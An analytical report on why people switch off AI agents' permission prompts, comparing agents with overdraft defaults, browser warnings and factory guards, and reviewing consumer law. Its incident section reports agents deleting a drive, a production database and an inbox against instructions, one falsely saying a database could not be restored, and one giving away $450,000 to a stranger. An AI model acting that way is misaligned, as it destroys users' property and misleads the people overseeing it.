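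Many developers approve actions without close review, even though they can usually read the command in a prompt, which should give them an advantage over the shop owner. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they did this for seven types of action, including running destructive commands, reading passwords and other secrets, and connecting to the internet. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type.

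Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first group have the skill to check a command and use that skill on code every day. But code stays in the project, where a mistake can still be found later, while a command runs once and may leave no trace in the finished work.

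Developers who had heard of problems with agents tended to review agents' actions less closely. Of the 147 who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 103 (70%) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 20 (43%) of the 46 who had not. The odds ratio was 3.02 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.38). It was still 2.76 after the researchers adjusted for how people had joined the survey and for how often and how long they had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

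This suggests that awareness alone is not enough to make people read prompts. It doesn't show that hearing about an accident makes people careless, since some developers may know about worrying practices because they work that way themselves. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or stop an operation, also reported more approval without close review than the other developers for six of the seven types of action.

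Developers who inspected diffs, which compare a file line by line before and after a change, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without reading them. All of these answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Approving a request without reading it can also be reasonable if the agent is working in a sandbox.

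In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of the 107 respondents who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About a third looked at the file named in the request, and a quarter focused on the command or the title. One person they interviewed said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

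People use a few quick signs to decide which requests to check carefully. In the survey, 77% looked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost everyone was more willing to allow read-only actions. This approach works well when a dangerous request looks strange, but badly when the request is close to what the user wanted. Someone who has asked an agent to clear out temporary files expects a deletion command and may not notice that it names the wrong folder.

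Some practitioners also consider whether they could undo the damage. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the entire C drive, preferred to delete things by hand and relied on backups and Git, a common version-control program, in case something went wrong. Approving an action quickly is much less risky for that person than for the shop owner.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in *From Preventive to Reactive*, for which they interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them write security-sensitive code with an AI assistant. None of the engineers mentioned security in their first instructions, including some who had just explained the relevant weakness in the interview. Those who had learned their trade before AI tools arrived did not do reliably better or worse than those who had learned it after. The sample was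 small, and the engineers were writing code rather than approving actions.

### Skill at the prompt and skill afterwards

Skill may therefore matter more for recovering from a bad action than for refusing it. To refuse a dangerous command, a person has to be paying attention when it appears among dozens of harmless ones. Recovery starts once the person knows something has gone wrong, when they usually have time to think, search for instructions or ask for help, and knowledge of backups and version control becomes useful. This fits the finding that novices abandoned troubled Claude Code sessions about three times as often as everyone else.

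A simple model shows how much the ability to repair damage could matter. If a user refuses a share *d* of dangerous commands and can repair the damage from a share *r* of the rest, then (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) of the commands end in lasting loss. Suppose a novice and an expert both refuse 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, but the expert can repair the damage in 90% of the remaining cases and the novice in 40% (these recovery rates are invented). About 9% of dangerous commands would then end in lasting loss for the expert, compared with 52% for the novice.

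| | Refused | Repaired | Lasting losses per 100 dangerous commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14% | 90% | 9 |
| Novice | 14% | 40% | 52 |
| Novice who refuses twice as many | 28% | 40% | 43 |
| Novice with the expert's means of recovery | 14% | 90% | 9 |

Doubling the novice's success at the prompt prevents nine of the 52 losses. Giving the novice the expert's means of recovery prevents 43.

The assumption that both refuse the same share is weak, because none of these studies gave novices and experts the same prompts. Experts may well do better. But even if the expert refused 30% and the novice only 5%, the expert would suffer seven lasting losses and the novice 57, and most of that gap would still come from the difference in recovery. The model isn't useful for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment to a stranger or revealing a password, because *r* is then close to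 zero for everyone. The only protection against such actions is to stop them beforehand.

### Four incidents

Four well-known accidents offer a rough check on this argument. They can show which protections failed and what allowed people to recover, but not whether novices or experts have more accidents, because well-known cases aren't a representative sample. An accident is more likely to make the news if the loss is large or the victim's job makes it ironic. A developer who restores a folder in a minute has little to report, and a novice may not notice for months that some photos are missing.

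In late 2025 a Greek photographer and graphic designer was using Antigravity, Google's programming agent, to build a program that would sort his pictures by rating. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), he knew a little about coding web pages but was not a developer. He had switched on Turbo mode, Antigravity's fully autonomous mode. The agent ran a command meant to clear the project's temporary files, but it targeted the whole D drive and bypassed the Recycle Bin. He couldn't recover the deleted files, but he had copies of most of them on another drive. An approval prompt would have given him a chance to stop the command, but he would have had to notice the wrong location in what looked like a routine clean-up.

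In July 2025, a programming agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent then told him that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin knew the software business well but was a novice at recovery. He recovered the data, manually according to Fortune (2025) and through a rollback according to The Register. Replit's chief executive then announced an automatic separation between test and live databases and a mode in which the agent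 could only plan.

Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety as a director of alignment at Meta, had far more relevant expertise. In February 2026 she told OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email, but it began deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that her real inbox was too large for the instruction she had used in the trial. Ahmed mentions "compaction", in which software condenses a long session to fit within the model's limits and can lose earlier instructions. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". Tom's Hardware reported that readers told her afterwards that OpenClaw has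 a built-in "stop" message.

The largest loss also involved an expert. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that a researcher in the group behind OpenAI's Codex gave an OpenClaw agent its own X account and a cryptocurrency wallet. He said a stranger begged the agent for money and it gave away all its tokens, worth $450,000. The agent could evidently send them without his approval. Cryptocurrency payments generally can't be reversed, so his programming skill was of little use afterward.

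None of these people is known to have approved the harmful action at a prompt, so the incidents are not direct evidence about how well users judge requests. Lemkin, a businessman, and Yue, an AI safety specialist, made an earlier mistake. Each told the agent to ask first and thought that it would have to. But an instruction doesn't block the action as a permission prompt does, and the model can fail to follow it.

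Skill also doesn't fully explain who recovered in these incidents, because it can help a user find a backup or a rollback only if one already exists. The photographer was the least technically skilled of the four, but he kept most of his files because he had a second copy. Lemkin recovered his database because Replit's system could restore it, though he didn't know that at first. The Codex researcher knew more about agents than either of them, but no one could recover the money from where he had put it.

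## Who gives up protective defaults in other markets?

People have been giving up protections in banking, web browsers and factories for longer than they have with AI agents, and the kind of person who does so differs between these markets. In American banking, the customers who most needed protection from overdraft fees were the most likely to give it up. Web browser users who showed signs of technical skill ignored several kinds of security warning more often than other users did. In German metalworking firms, the people who ran the machines every day usually disabled the guards themselves.

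### The overdraft default

An overdraft occurs when a customer spends more than an account holds and the bank covers the difference, usually for a fee. Until 2010, most American banks did this for every kind of payment. Since then, a federal rule has barred them from charging the fee on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off debit-card purchases unless the customer has agreed to it. Without that agreement, the bank normally declines the payment and charges nothing. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's help page *What can I do if my bank charged me a fee*, banks may still charge for overdrafts on cheques and recurring payments without consent.

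*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) cites a study by a federal bank regulator in which the median debit-card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repaid after a week, that fee was equivalent to an annual interest rate of about 7,000% (27/20 × 365/7 × 100). Three quarters of customers in the study never overdrew, while the 14% who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of the fees. These frequent overdrafters were disproportionately poor and from ethnic minorities.

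Regulators expected inertia to protect overdraft customers. They were thinking of retirement saving, where some employers had begun to enrol new staff automatically and let them opt out, which nearly doubled participation in one study, to more than 85%. But overdraft customers behaved differently. Willis gives figures from one large bank and from a CFPB study of several large banks, both for late 2010, a few months after the rule took effect.

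| Source | Earlier overdrafts | Customers who had agreed to the fees |
|---|---|---|
| One large bank | Fewer than 4 a year | 21% |
| One large bank | 4 to 9 a year | 41% |
| One large bank | 10 or more a year | 53% |
| CFPB study | 4 to 10 in six months | 35% |
| CFPB study | More than 10 in six months | 45% |
| CFPB study | All accounts | 15% |

At the banks with the highest rates, 66% of the heaviest overdrafters had agreed to the fees. Frequent overdrafters were more likely than other customers to give up the default, but they were probably still a minority of those who did. If 14 of every 100 customers overdraw often, 40% of those 14 agree to the fees, and 15 of the 100 agree overall, then frequent overdrafters make up 5.6 of the 15, or 37%. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from different samples.

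The banks worked hard to get customers' consent. They sent out stamped reply cards with a box to tick, put a consent button on cash-machine screens and stationed staff beside the machines. They phoned frequent overdrafters at home, and at least one bank offered employees a bonus for persuading them. Some online customers couldn't reach their accounts until they answered the question. New customers had to tick one box or the other, so they could no longer stay on the default by doing nothing. By 2012, some large banks had consent for more than half of their new accounts.

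In one survey, almost half of the people who had agreed to overdraft service for card and cash-machine transactions said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Many had also misunderstood the choice. Nearly two thirds wanted to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule doesn't affect, and 60% wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, which doesn't exist. In a 2012 survey, more than half of the people who had paid a card or cash-machine overdraft fee in the previous year did not believe they had ever agreed to the service.

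More than three quarters of overdrafters in the 2012 survey said they would rather have their card declined than pay a $35 fee, as did over half of those who had overdrawn more than ten times in a year. Ninety percent said they had overdrawn by mistake. Someone who is often short of money may still have good reason to want overdrafts, since a declined card can mean no petrol or medicine. Willis also accepts that a confused decision can turn out to be right, so the survey answers don't settle who was better off. The figures measure how often people overdrew, which depends on income as well as financial skill, so they show that the people most exposed to the harm left the default but only suggest that the least capable did.

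Overdraft and insufficient-funds fees came to more than $12 billion in 2025, according to CBS News' *Overdraft "protection" might be costing you* (2026). Raw Story's *Banks cheer as Trump admin helps them cash in* (2026) reports that banks took $1.6 billion in overdraft fees in the third quarter of 2026, the most in four years. Neither figure is limited to fees that require consent.

### Willis's four conditions

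Willis argues that the people a protective default would help most may be the most likely to give it up, because they are often the firm's most profitable customers and the firm concentrates its persuasion on them. She expects a protective default to fail when a motivated firm opposes it, the firm has access to the consumer, the decision is confusing, and the consumer's preferences are uncertain.

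Retirement saving met all of these conditions except opposition to the default. Employees found their plans confusing and didn't know how much they wanted to save, and employers could reach them easily. But employers and pension providers generally benefited when people stayed enrolled. So the confusion that keeps people on a default when no one is pushing them to leave also makes them easy to move when someone is.

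Two other cases support the emphasis on opposition from firms. American credit-card issuers also need consent before charging customers for exceeding their limit, but other rules in effect cap that fee at $35 a month, so most issuers decided that consent wasn't worth pursuing. In Sweden, the government ran a low-cost default pension fund and kept private firms out of the opt-out process, but the firms advertised heavily, and those with the most expensive funds were very successful at drawing people away.

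Agent makers have weaker and more mixed motives than banks for getting users to give up protective defaults. They earn nothing when an agent deletes a folder, whereas a bank earns a fee when a customer overdraws. Makers still have reasons to dislike permission prompts, which annoy customers, who may switch to a rival. An agent that never stops to ask can also do more billable work if the maker charges by use, but on a flat subscription the extra work costs the maker money. Makers also have reasons to keep users protected, since a customer who loses 15 years of photos may cancel, complain publicly or sue, and business customers may be reluctant to buy a product with a record of such losses.

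Agent makers also choose their own defaults, so a company that dislikes its default can change it, as Anthropic did in August, without persuading users to opt out. The overdraft case is a closer guide to what might happen if a law required prompts that makers didn't want. A maker could then comply but put a large "don't ask again" button on every prompt.

If a maker earned commission on its agent's purchases, it would have a motive much like a bank's, because it would earn more from users who had switched off purchase approval and the most from careless buyers. Meta currently requires separate approval for each Muse purchase, which works against that incentive. The Swedish case suggests looking beyond the maker too, since people who sell add-ons, write tutorials or manage a team may also want a user's agent to ask fewer questions.

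The maker has better access to the user than any bank does, because it controls the screen when a prompt interrupts the job. The decision is also confusing, because settings with similar names can remove very different checks. The shop owner is also likely to be unsure of her preferences. She wants a tidy desktop and her photos intact, and has probably never considered how much risk to the photos she would accept to save an hour. An engineer who keeps everything under version control may have firmer preferences, and Willis expects people with firm preferences to resist both defaults and sales pitches.

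Consumer agents therefore meet three of the conditions, but it is unclear whether anyone opposes the default. On Willis's account, most novices would stay on a protective default as long as nobody gains by moving them off it.

### Leaving without learning

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, explain how people can leave a default unwisely even if nobody pushes them. They distinguish the effort of opting out, such as a click, from the effort of finding out what the default and the alternatives would mean for them. They argue that when finding out takes a lot of effort, people don't learn about their options but can still opt out, acting on whatever impression they already have. Many scholars had assumed that both kinds of effort keep people on the default, since a person who knows nothing about the alternatives has no reason to choose one.

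For example, suppose the shop owner expects full autonomy to save her time worth $50 over a year. She thinks there is a 1% chance that her laptop is set up so that the agent will destroy photos worth $1,000. Finding out for certain would take an afternoon and cost her $60 in lost work, while the click takes almost no time.

| Choice | Her expected gain |
|---|---|
| Keep the default | $0 |
| Click without learning more | $50 − (1% × $1,000) = $40 |
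| Learn first, then click only if it is safe | (99% × $50) − $60 = −$10.50 |

She clicks, which is sensible given what she believes. But if the true chance is 10%, clicking costs her $50 on average, and she should have kept the default. She would have kept it if clicking had taken $45 worth of effort. Making the information harder to get would not have changed her choice, because she had already decided not to look for it.

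Learning first is worthwhile only if it costs her less than $9.50. If she trusted the agent more and put the risk at one in a thousand, it would have to cost less than a dollar. So the people who most underestimate the risk see the least reason to check.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's main example is retirement saving, the standard case of a default that people keep. About 60% of employees switched away from a default of saving nothing, and a similar share switched away from a default of saving 3% of their pay. To decide well, they would have had to estimate their lifetime income and future needs, and few could have done that well. This is consistent with the high participation that Willis describes, because an employee who raises her contribution from 3% to 6% leaves the default rate but stays in the plan.

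Programmers, like novices, may misjudge how often an agent goes wrong when they opt out of its safety defaults. The mistake does less harm to programmers who have backups.

### Browser warnings

Browser data offer some evidence that skilled people give up protection more readily. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how people responded to about 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. The browsers warned about malware (harmful software), phishing (sites that trick people into revealing passwords) and SSL errors (failures to verify a secure connection to the right site). Users could leave or click through to the site.

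The browsers didn't measure skill, so Akhawe and Felt used two substitutes. One was using Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, and the other was using "nightly" browser versions, which change every day and are meant for developers and enthusiasts. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

| Warning | Windows | Linux | Standard version | Nightly version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
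| Firefox malware | 7.1% | 18.2% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Firefox phishing | 8.9% | 34.8% | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| Firefox SSL | 32.5% | 58.7% | 32.2% (beta) | 43.0% |
| Chrome malware | 23.5% | 13.9% | 23.2% | 54.8% |
| Chrome phishing | 17.9% | 31.0% | 18.0% | 20.4% |
| Chrome SSL | 71.1% | 64.2% | 70.2% | 74.0% |

Linux users clicked through four of the six kinds of warning more often than Windows users, but they clicked through Chrome's malware and SSL warnings less often. The Linux figure for Firefox SSL is based on only 58 warnings. Nightly users clicked through some warnings much more often and others about equally often. Both groups tended to click through more, but not for every warning, and Akhawe and Felt did not test their assumption that people who use early versions are more skilled.

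Linux users had some reason to ignore malware warnings, since little malware targeted their system. That doesn't explain the phishing results, because Linux gives no extra protection against a site that tricks its visitors. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical users may trust their computers' security more, be more curious about a blocked site, or feel patronised by the warning.

They also cite an earlier study with the opposite result. Its researchers interviewed 20 people about an SSL warning on a bank's website, and the advanced users said they would not click through, while the novices said they would. The two results may be compatible, because the interviews concerned one site where a mistake could be expensive, whereas the browser data covered sites of every kind. A skilled person might ignore a warning on a hobby forum but not at the bank.

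Extra clicks did little to deter people from bypassing browser warnings. Firefox required three clicks to pass an SSL warning, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Chrome required two clicks to pass malware and phishing warnings and Firefox only one, yet Chrome's users clicked through more often. One more click rarely changes the mind of someone who has already decided to proceed. But a person who clicks through one browser warning will still see the next one, unlike a person who puts an agent in bypass mode.

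### Defeated machine guards

Factory guards are a closer parallel to bypass mode, because a worker who disables one often leaves it disabled. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied the disabling of guards for Germany's workplace accident insurers in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. The guards included covers, fences, and switches that stop a machine when someone opens a door. In a survey of 940 people, most of them safety specialists, respondents estimated on average that 37% of guards in metalworking were disabled. In *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*, Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) divide that figure into 14% disabled permanently and 23% disabled temporarily.

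The researchers also analysed 202 actual cases. According to the full report from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, the operators had usually disabled the guards themselves, which took about 12 minutes on average. Around a quarter said it made their work faster or more productive, and about as many wanted a better view of the work. For 30 to 40% of the machines on which someone had disabled a guard for normal running or for setting up, the job could not be done safely with the guard in place.

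The operators rated the danger at 2.53 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while inspectors rated it at 4.23. More than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe. DGUV attributes this partly to experience, because each uneventful day at an unguarded machine makes the danger seem smaller. The same thing happened more quickly to the Codex user who lost files after one good day with Full access. Although inspectors may exaggerate risk, 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents had occurred on these machines. A missing guard did not necessarily cause all of them.

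DGUV did not break the cases down by skill. The operators knew their machines well enough to run them every day, but they could still be novices at tasks such as reaching safely into a jammed press. They cleared faults themselves in 94% of cases, and only 36% had training for it.

Almost 60% of the cases came from firms that tolerated defeated guards, and in 14% the operators were expected to defeat them. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had demonstrated how. This resembles Willis's condition of a motivated firm, except that the firm gained from faster work while the operator risked injury.

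The problem has persisted. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety specialists, conducted between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that guards were defeated on 27% of machines, most often while someone was clearing a fault, setting up or making repairs. The fall from 37% isn't a reliable sign of progress, since the earlier survey counted guards in metalworking and the later one counted machines across many industries. The estimated share of machines with defeated guards was 33% in companies where managers tolerated the practice, at least in some circumstances, and 23% elsewhere. Among respondents, 45% said workers often or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), defeated guards cause about 10,000 injuries a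 year.

### What to expect from agents

Unskilled people are most likely to give up a protection when they can opt out with one click, the danger is hard to judge, and someone profits from persuading them. Consumer agents already meet the first two conditions. If makers or sellers come to profit from unsupervised purchases, the overdraft case suggests that they will target the users who spend most carelessly, and that those users will switch off approval more often than others. Without that motive, many novices would probably keep the default, but some would still make an uninformed choice to opt out wherever a prompt offers an easy way to stop the questions. Moving the opt-out button would then change the opt-out rate a great deal, even if users had learned nothing new about the risk.

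Skilled people opt out of protective defaults more often when opting out takes some knowledge and they trust themselves to notice or repair a mistake. This fits coding agents such as Claude Code, where users have to look for bypass mode, and it is consistent with users giving agents more autonomy the longer they use them. More novices would use bypass mode if they could copy the command from a tutorial. Usage data would then show a growing share of bypass sessions from people who abandon the work when it goes wrong.

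Novices and experts both give up a protection when it slows the job, as it did in German factories. This is likely to matter most for coding agents, because a long programming task can produce dozens of prompts and an employer may welcome the time saved by turning them off. Opt-outs should then rise with the number of interruptions at every skill level, and fall when a less intrusive check replaces the prompts. If a consumer agent asked before opening each of the 180 files on a desktop, novices and experts would soon look for a way to turn the prompts off, but they would have much less reason to if it asked only before a purchase or a permanent deletion.

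## What kind of consumer does the law tell companies to plan for?

Consumer law mostly requires companies to plan for a reasonable customer, who is more capable than the least sophisticated likely user. US debt-collection law requires them to plan for a less capable customer, but it doesn't cover software. The US ban on unfair practices is a greater legal risk for agent makers, because regulators have used it against settings that people didn't understand, even when the company had made no false statement.

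### The least sophisticated consumer

In 1991 a collection agency tried to recover $9.42 that Christ Clomon allegedly owed to a seller of magazine subscriptions. It sent her six form letters, five of them on the letterhead of its lawyer, Philip Jackson, with a printed copy of his signature. Jackson had approved the wording but had never looked at Clomon's file. The agency's computers sent such letters to about a million debtors a year.

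Jackson argued that the letters were accurate because he was a lawyer and they came from him. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him in *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993). The judges asked how the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand the letters, and concluded that she would think a lawyer had personally considered her case. Jackson had to pay Clomon $1,000, although the letters had cost her nothing.

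The test grew out of general consumer protection law. In 1937 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a scheme for selling encyclopedias, that a false statement can deceive inexperienced people even if an expert would see through it. In 1944 an appeals court described the public as including "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". In 1961 the Second Circuit told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, to judge whether language was deceptive by its effect on the least sophisticated readers. Judges later applied the same idea to the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which bans misleading ways of collecting debts. They reasoned that a test based on the average reader would fail to protect people of below-average sophistication, who are especially vulnerable to fraud.

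Courts presume that even the least sophisticated consumer has a rudimentary knowledge of the world and will read a notice with some care. *Loeffler v. Fleming* (2023) restates that limit, along with an older description of her as less astute than a "Philadelphia lawyer" or even the ordinary consumer. One court approved a collection letter with the required information on the back, because the front told people to turn it over. Another found a violation in a letter that gave people 30 days to respond but demanded payment within 10. A letter can be deceptive if it has two reasonable meanings and one of them is wrong, but a collector isn't liable for a bizarre misreading.

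The test governs what debt collectors communicate to debtors, so a judge would have no reason to apply it to an agent's settings unless a debt collector were using the agent to contact people. It still describes the shop owner quite well. She will read a short message with some care, but she won't guess that permission to tidy files covers deleting them permanently.

### The reasonable consumer

The FTC has since adopted a higher standard for deception. In its 1983 policy statement, the FTC said it takes the perspective of "a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". A company can break the rule even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a practice mainly affects or targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react.

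The result can therefore depend on a product's customers. Suppose a button misleads 2% of programmers and 40% of office workers (invented figures). If the maker sells the agent only to programmers, the FTC would probably not object. If it sells to equal numbers of both, the button misleads 21% of customers, which could well be a significant minority, though no fixed percentage defines one. If the maker advertises the agent to ordinary people as a way to organise their desktops, it would find it hard to argue that it intended the product only for engineers.

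### Harm that people cannot reasonably avoid

A practice can also be unfair without deceiving anyone. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The FTC applied this test to a default setting in 2011. FrostWire for Android was a free app for sharing files with other people's phones and computers. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2011) describes how installation ended with a screen of boxes, already ticked, for pictures, videos, music and other types of file. Anyone who pressed "Done" without unticking them made almost all the pictures, videos and music already on the phone available to strangers. A person with 200 photos who wanted to share ten had to share all 200, then withdraw the other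 190 one at a time, using a small lock icon that the app didn't explain.

The FTC argued that many users could not reasonably avoid exposing their private files. Nothing on the screen explained what would happen. Experience with other software wouldn't have warned them either, since many file-sharing programs, including FrostWire's own desktop version, didn't share users' own files by default. The default also had little benefit to outweigh the harm, because the company could have changed it with a little programming.

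FrostWire's desktop program led to a separate charge of deception. It stored downloads in a folder called "Save", next to one called "Shared", but shared the downloads anyway. If a user found the right setting and turned sharing off, the program stopped sharing new downloads but kept sharing the old ones.

FrostWire settled. According to the FTC's announcement, the order barred the company from using defaults likely to make people share files by accident. It also required FrostWire to explain clearly how to stop sharing and to provide free upgrades that corrected the problem. The commissioners approved the case 5–0. FrostWire admitted no violation, so the case shows what the FTC considers unfair but leaves open whether a judge would have agreed. MediaPost's *FrostWire Settles With FTC Over Privacy Default Settings* described it as apparently the first case of its kind against a mobile app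 developer.

The FTC sued Amazon in July 2014 over children's in-app purchases, and in April 2016 a judge ruled on the merits that Amazon was liable. Amazon had introduced in-app purchases in November 2011, and children playing games labelled "FREE" ran up charges on their parents' accounts, some by pressing buttons at random. The law firm Proskauer (2016) recounts that Amazon added some protection for charges over $20 in 2012 but didn't require the account holder's informed consent on its newer devices until June 2014.

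Amazon argued that its refunds had prevented any injury. According to the FTC's summary of the ruling, the judge answered that many customers probably never noticed the charges, and that time spent chasing a refund was itself an injury. Carrier Management (2016) reports that 1,573 customers asked for refunds and didn't get them. The judge also rejected the argument that parents could have avoided the charges, since most customers didn't know in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them. Finally, Amazon argued that people like a seamless experience, but the judge thought a clear request for consent at the start could be more seamless than Amazon's password prompts.

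The FTC concluded that businesses should picture a reasonable consumer who isn't familiar with their product. This standard is close to planning for a novice, and it suits AI agents because even experienced computer users may not know how an agent fails.

The judge refused to ban Amazon from repeating the practice, because the company had already changed its design. He later ordered a year-long refund process but rejected the FTC's request for a lump sum of $26.5 million (Fortune, 2016). Both sides appealed, then dropped their appeals in 2017 (Benton, *FTC, Amazon to Withdraw Appeals*). The FTC (2017) said that more than $70 million in charges could be eligible for refunds.

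Amazon's new design is a useful precedent for agent makers. Before customers made their first purchase, Amazon asked them whether to require a password for every later one. The judge saw little danger of further violations under this system, even though parents could still switch the password off. The analogy is weaker for a maker who argues that one informed choice is enough to make full autonomy fair, because a parent who turns off the password knows roughly what a purchase is, while the shop owner can't list the things a command might do to her laptop.

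### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC is investigating AI companies over possible violations of consumer-protection law. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) gives the details from Curi's source. The FTC sent the demands on October 14. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to make senior AI executives testify about their products. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the demands to growing public concern about the most advanced models.

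The agency uses such demands to gather evidence before it decides whether to sue, so they do not mean it has found that either company broke the law. The reported demands are not specifically about permission settings, but the marketing materials could still matter for defaults because they would help show which customers each company was trying to attract and what it told them about the risks.

### Average and vulnerable consumers in Europe

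European Union law assumes by default an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which contains the main rules, makes an exception for practices that a trader could expect to affect mainly an identifiable group of people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Authorities judge those practices by their effect on an average member of that group.

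In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions. The case, Compass Banca (C-646/22), concerned an Italian bank that had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. An authority must still show that such a joint offer was likely to distort people's choices in the circumstances before treating it as unfair. It can then require a reasonable pause between the two contracts, unless a milder remedy would work. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to an agent's prompts, because even attentive people get used to prompts and miss a dangerous request.

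The law may soon change. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If they adopt the regulation, its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover in cases it handles itself.

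The proposal would change the listed causes of consumer vulnerability to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that being vulnerable would no longer be enough to qualify. She argues that anyone can become vulnerable online through exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble.

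Neither wording clearly covers the shop owner. She isn't ill, very young or especially credulous, and not knowing what a deletion command does doesn't really count as a misfortune. Unless regulators interpret "circumstance" generously, they would probably treat her as an average consumer, even though she is a novice at the relevant task.

Other parts of the proposal could affect permission screens more directly. It would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate people, and blacklist ten practices as always unfair, including making refusal deliberately complicated and repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision. It also has rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* mentions shopping agents in particular. Sibony and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the proposal would protect consumers well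 when agents are involved. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that current EU law doesn't protect a consumer's agent from manipulation by others.

The Commission also considered a rule that would have turned off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, until the user turned them on. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it chose instead mainly to require an off switch, partly because it worried about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. If legislators took the same approach to agents, a company could start everyone in full autonomy as long as people could turn it off. The off switch would help the shop owner only if she already knew that she should use it.

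### Foreseeable harm in British finance

Britain's Consumer Duty is closer to the idea of a least sophisticated likely user. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority has required financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Firms must also check that their communications work for the people likely to receive them, and consider customers with characteristics of vulnerability, such as low knowledge or confidence. A bank can't rely on an accurate warning alone if its records show that customers keep misunderstanding it.

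The duty doesn't require a firm to prevent every loss, and a firm isn't at fault for a risk inherent in a product if it reasonably believes that the customer understood and accepted it. The duty also covers only financial services, so it would apply to a bank offering an agent that could move customers' money, but not to a software company offering one that could delete their photos.

### One button under each test

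Suppose an agent asks to move a file on the shop owner's desktop. The prompt offers "Allow", "Refuse" and "Allow full access". The last option turns on bypass mode and removes the sandbox. She thinks it covers only the desktop folder, and she clicks it to stop the questions. An hour later the agent permanently deletes product photos from another part of the laptop.

If debt-collection law applied, the label would probably fail, because it can reasonably be read two ways and her reading is wrong. A sentence beside the button, such as "The agent can delete anything on this computer without asking you", would probably fix it, since even the least sophisticated consumer reads with some care. Under the FTC's deception rule, the label alone might be acceptable in a tool for programmers but not in an agent advertised to people with messy desktops. The added sentence would probably satisfy this rule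 too.

Unfairness is harder to judge because it depends on the harm as well as the wording. Losing irreplaceable photos could be a substantial injury, especially if the same button exposed many users to that risk. The maker would argue that she could have avoided the loss by refusing or making a backup. She also chose something other than the default, whereas FrostWire users had only accepted the app's default settings. She could reply that she was never told what she was choosing.

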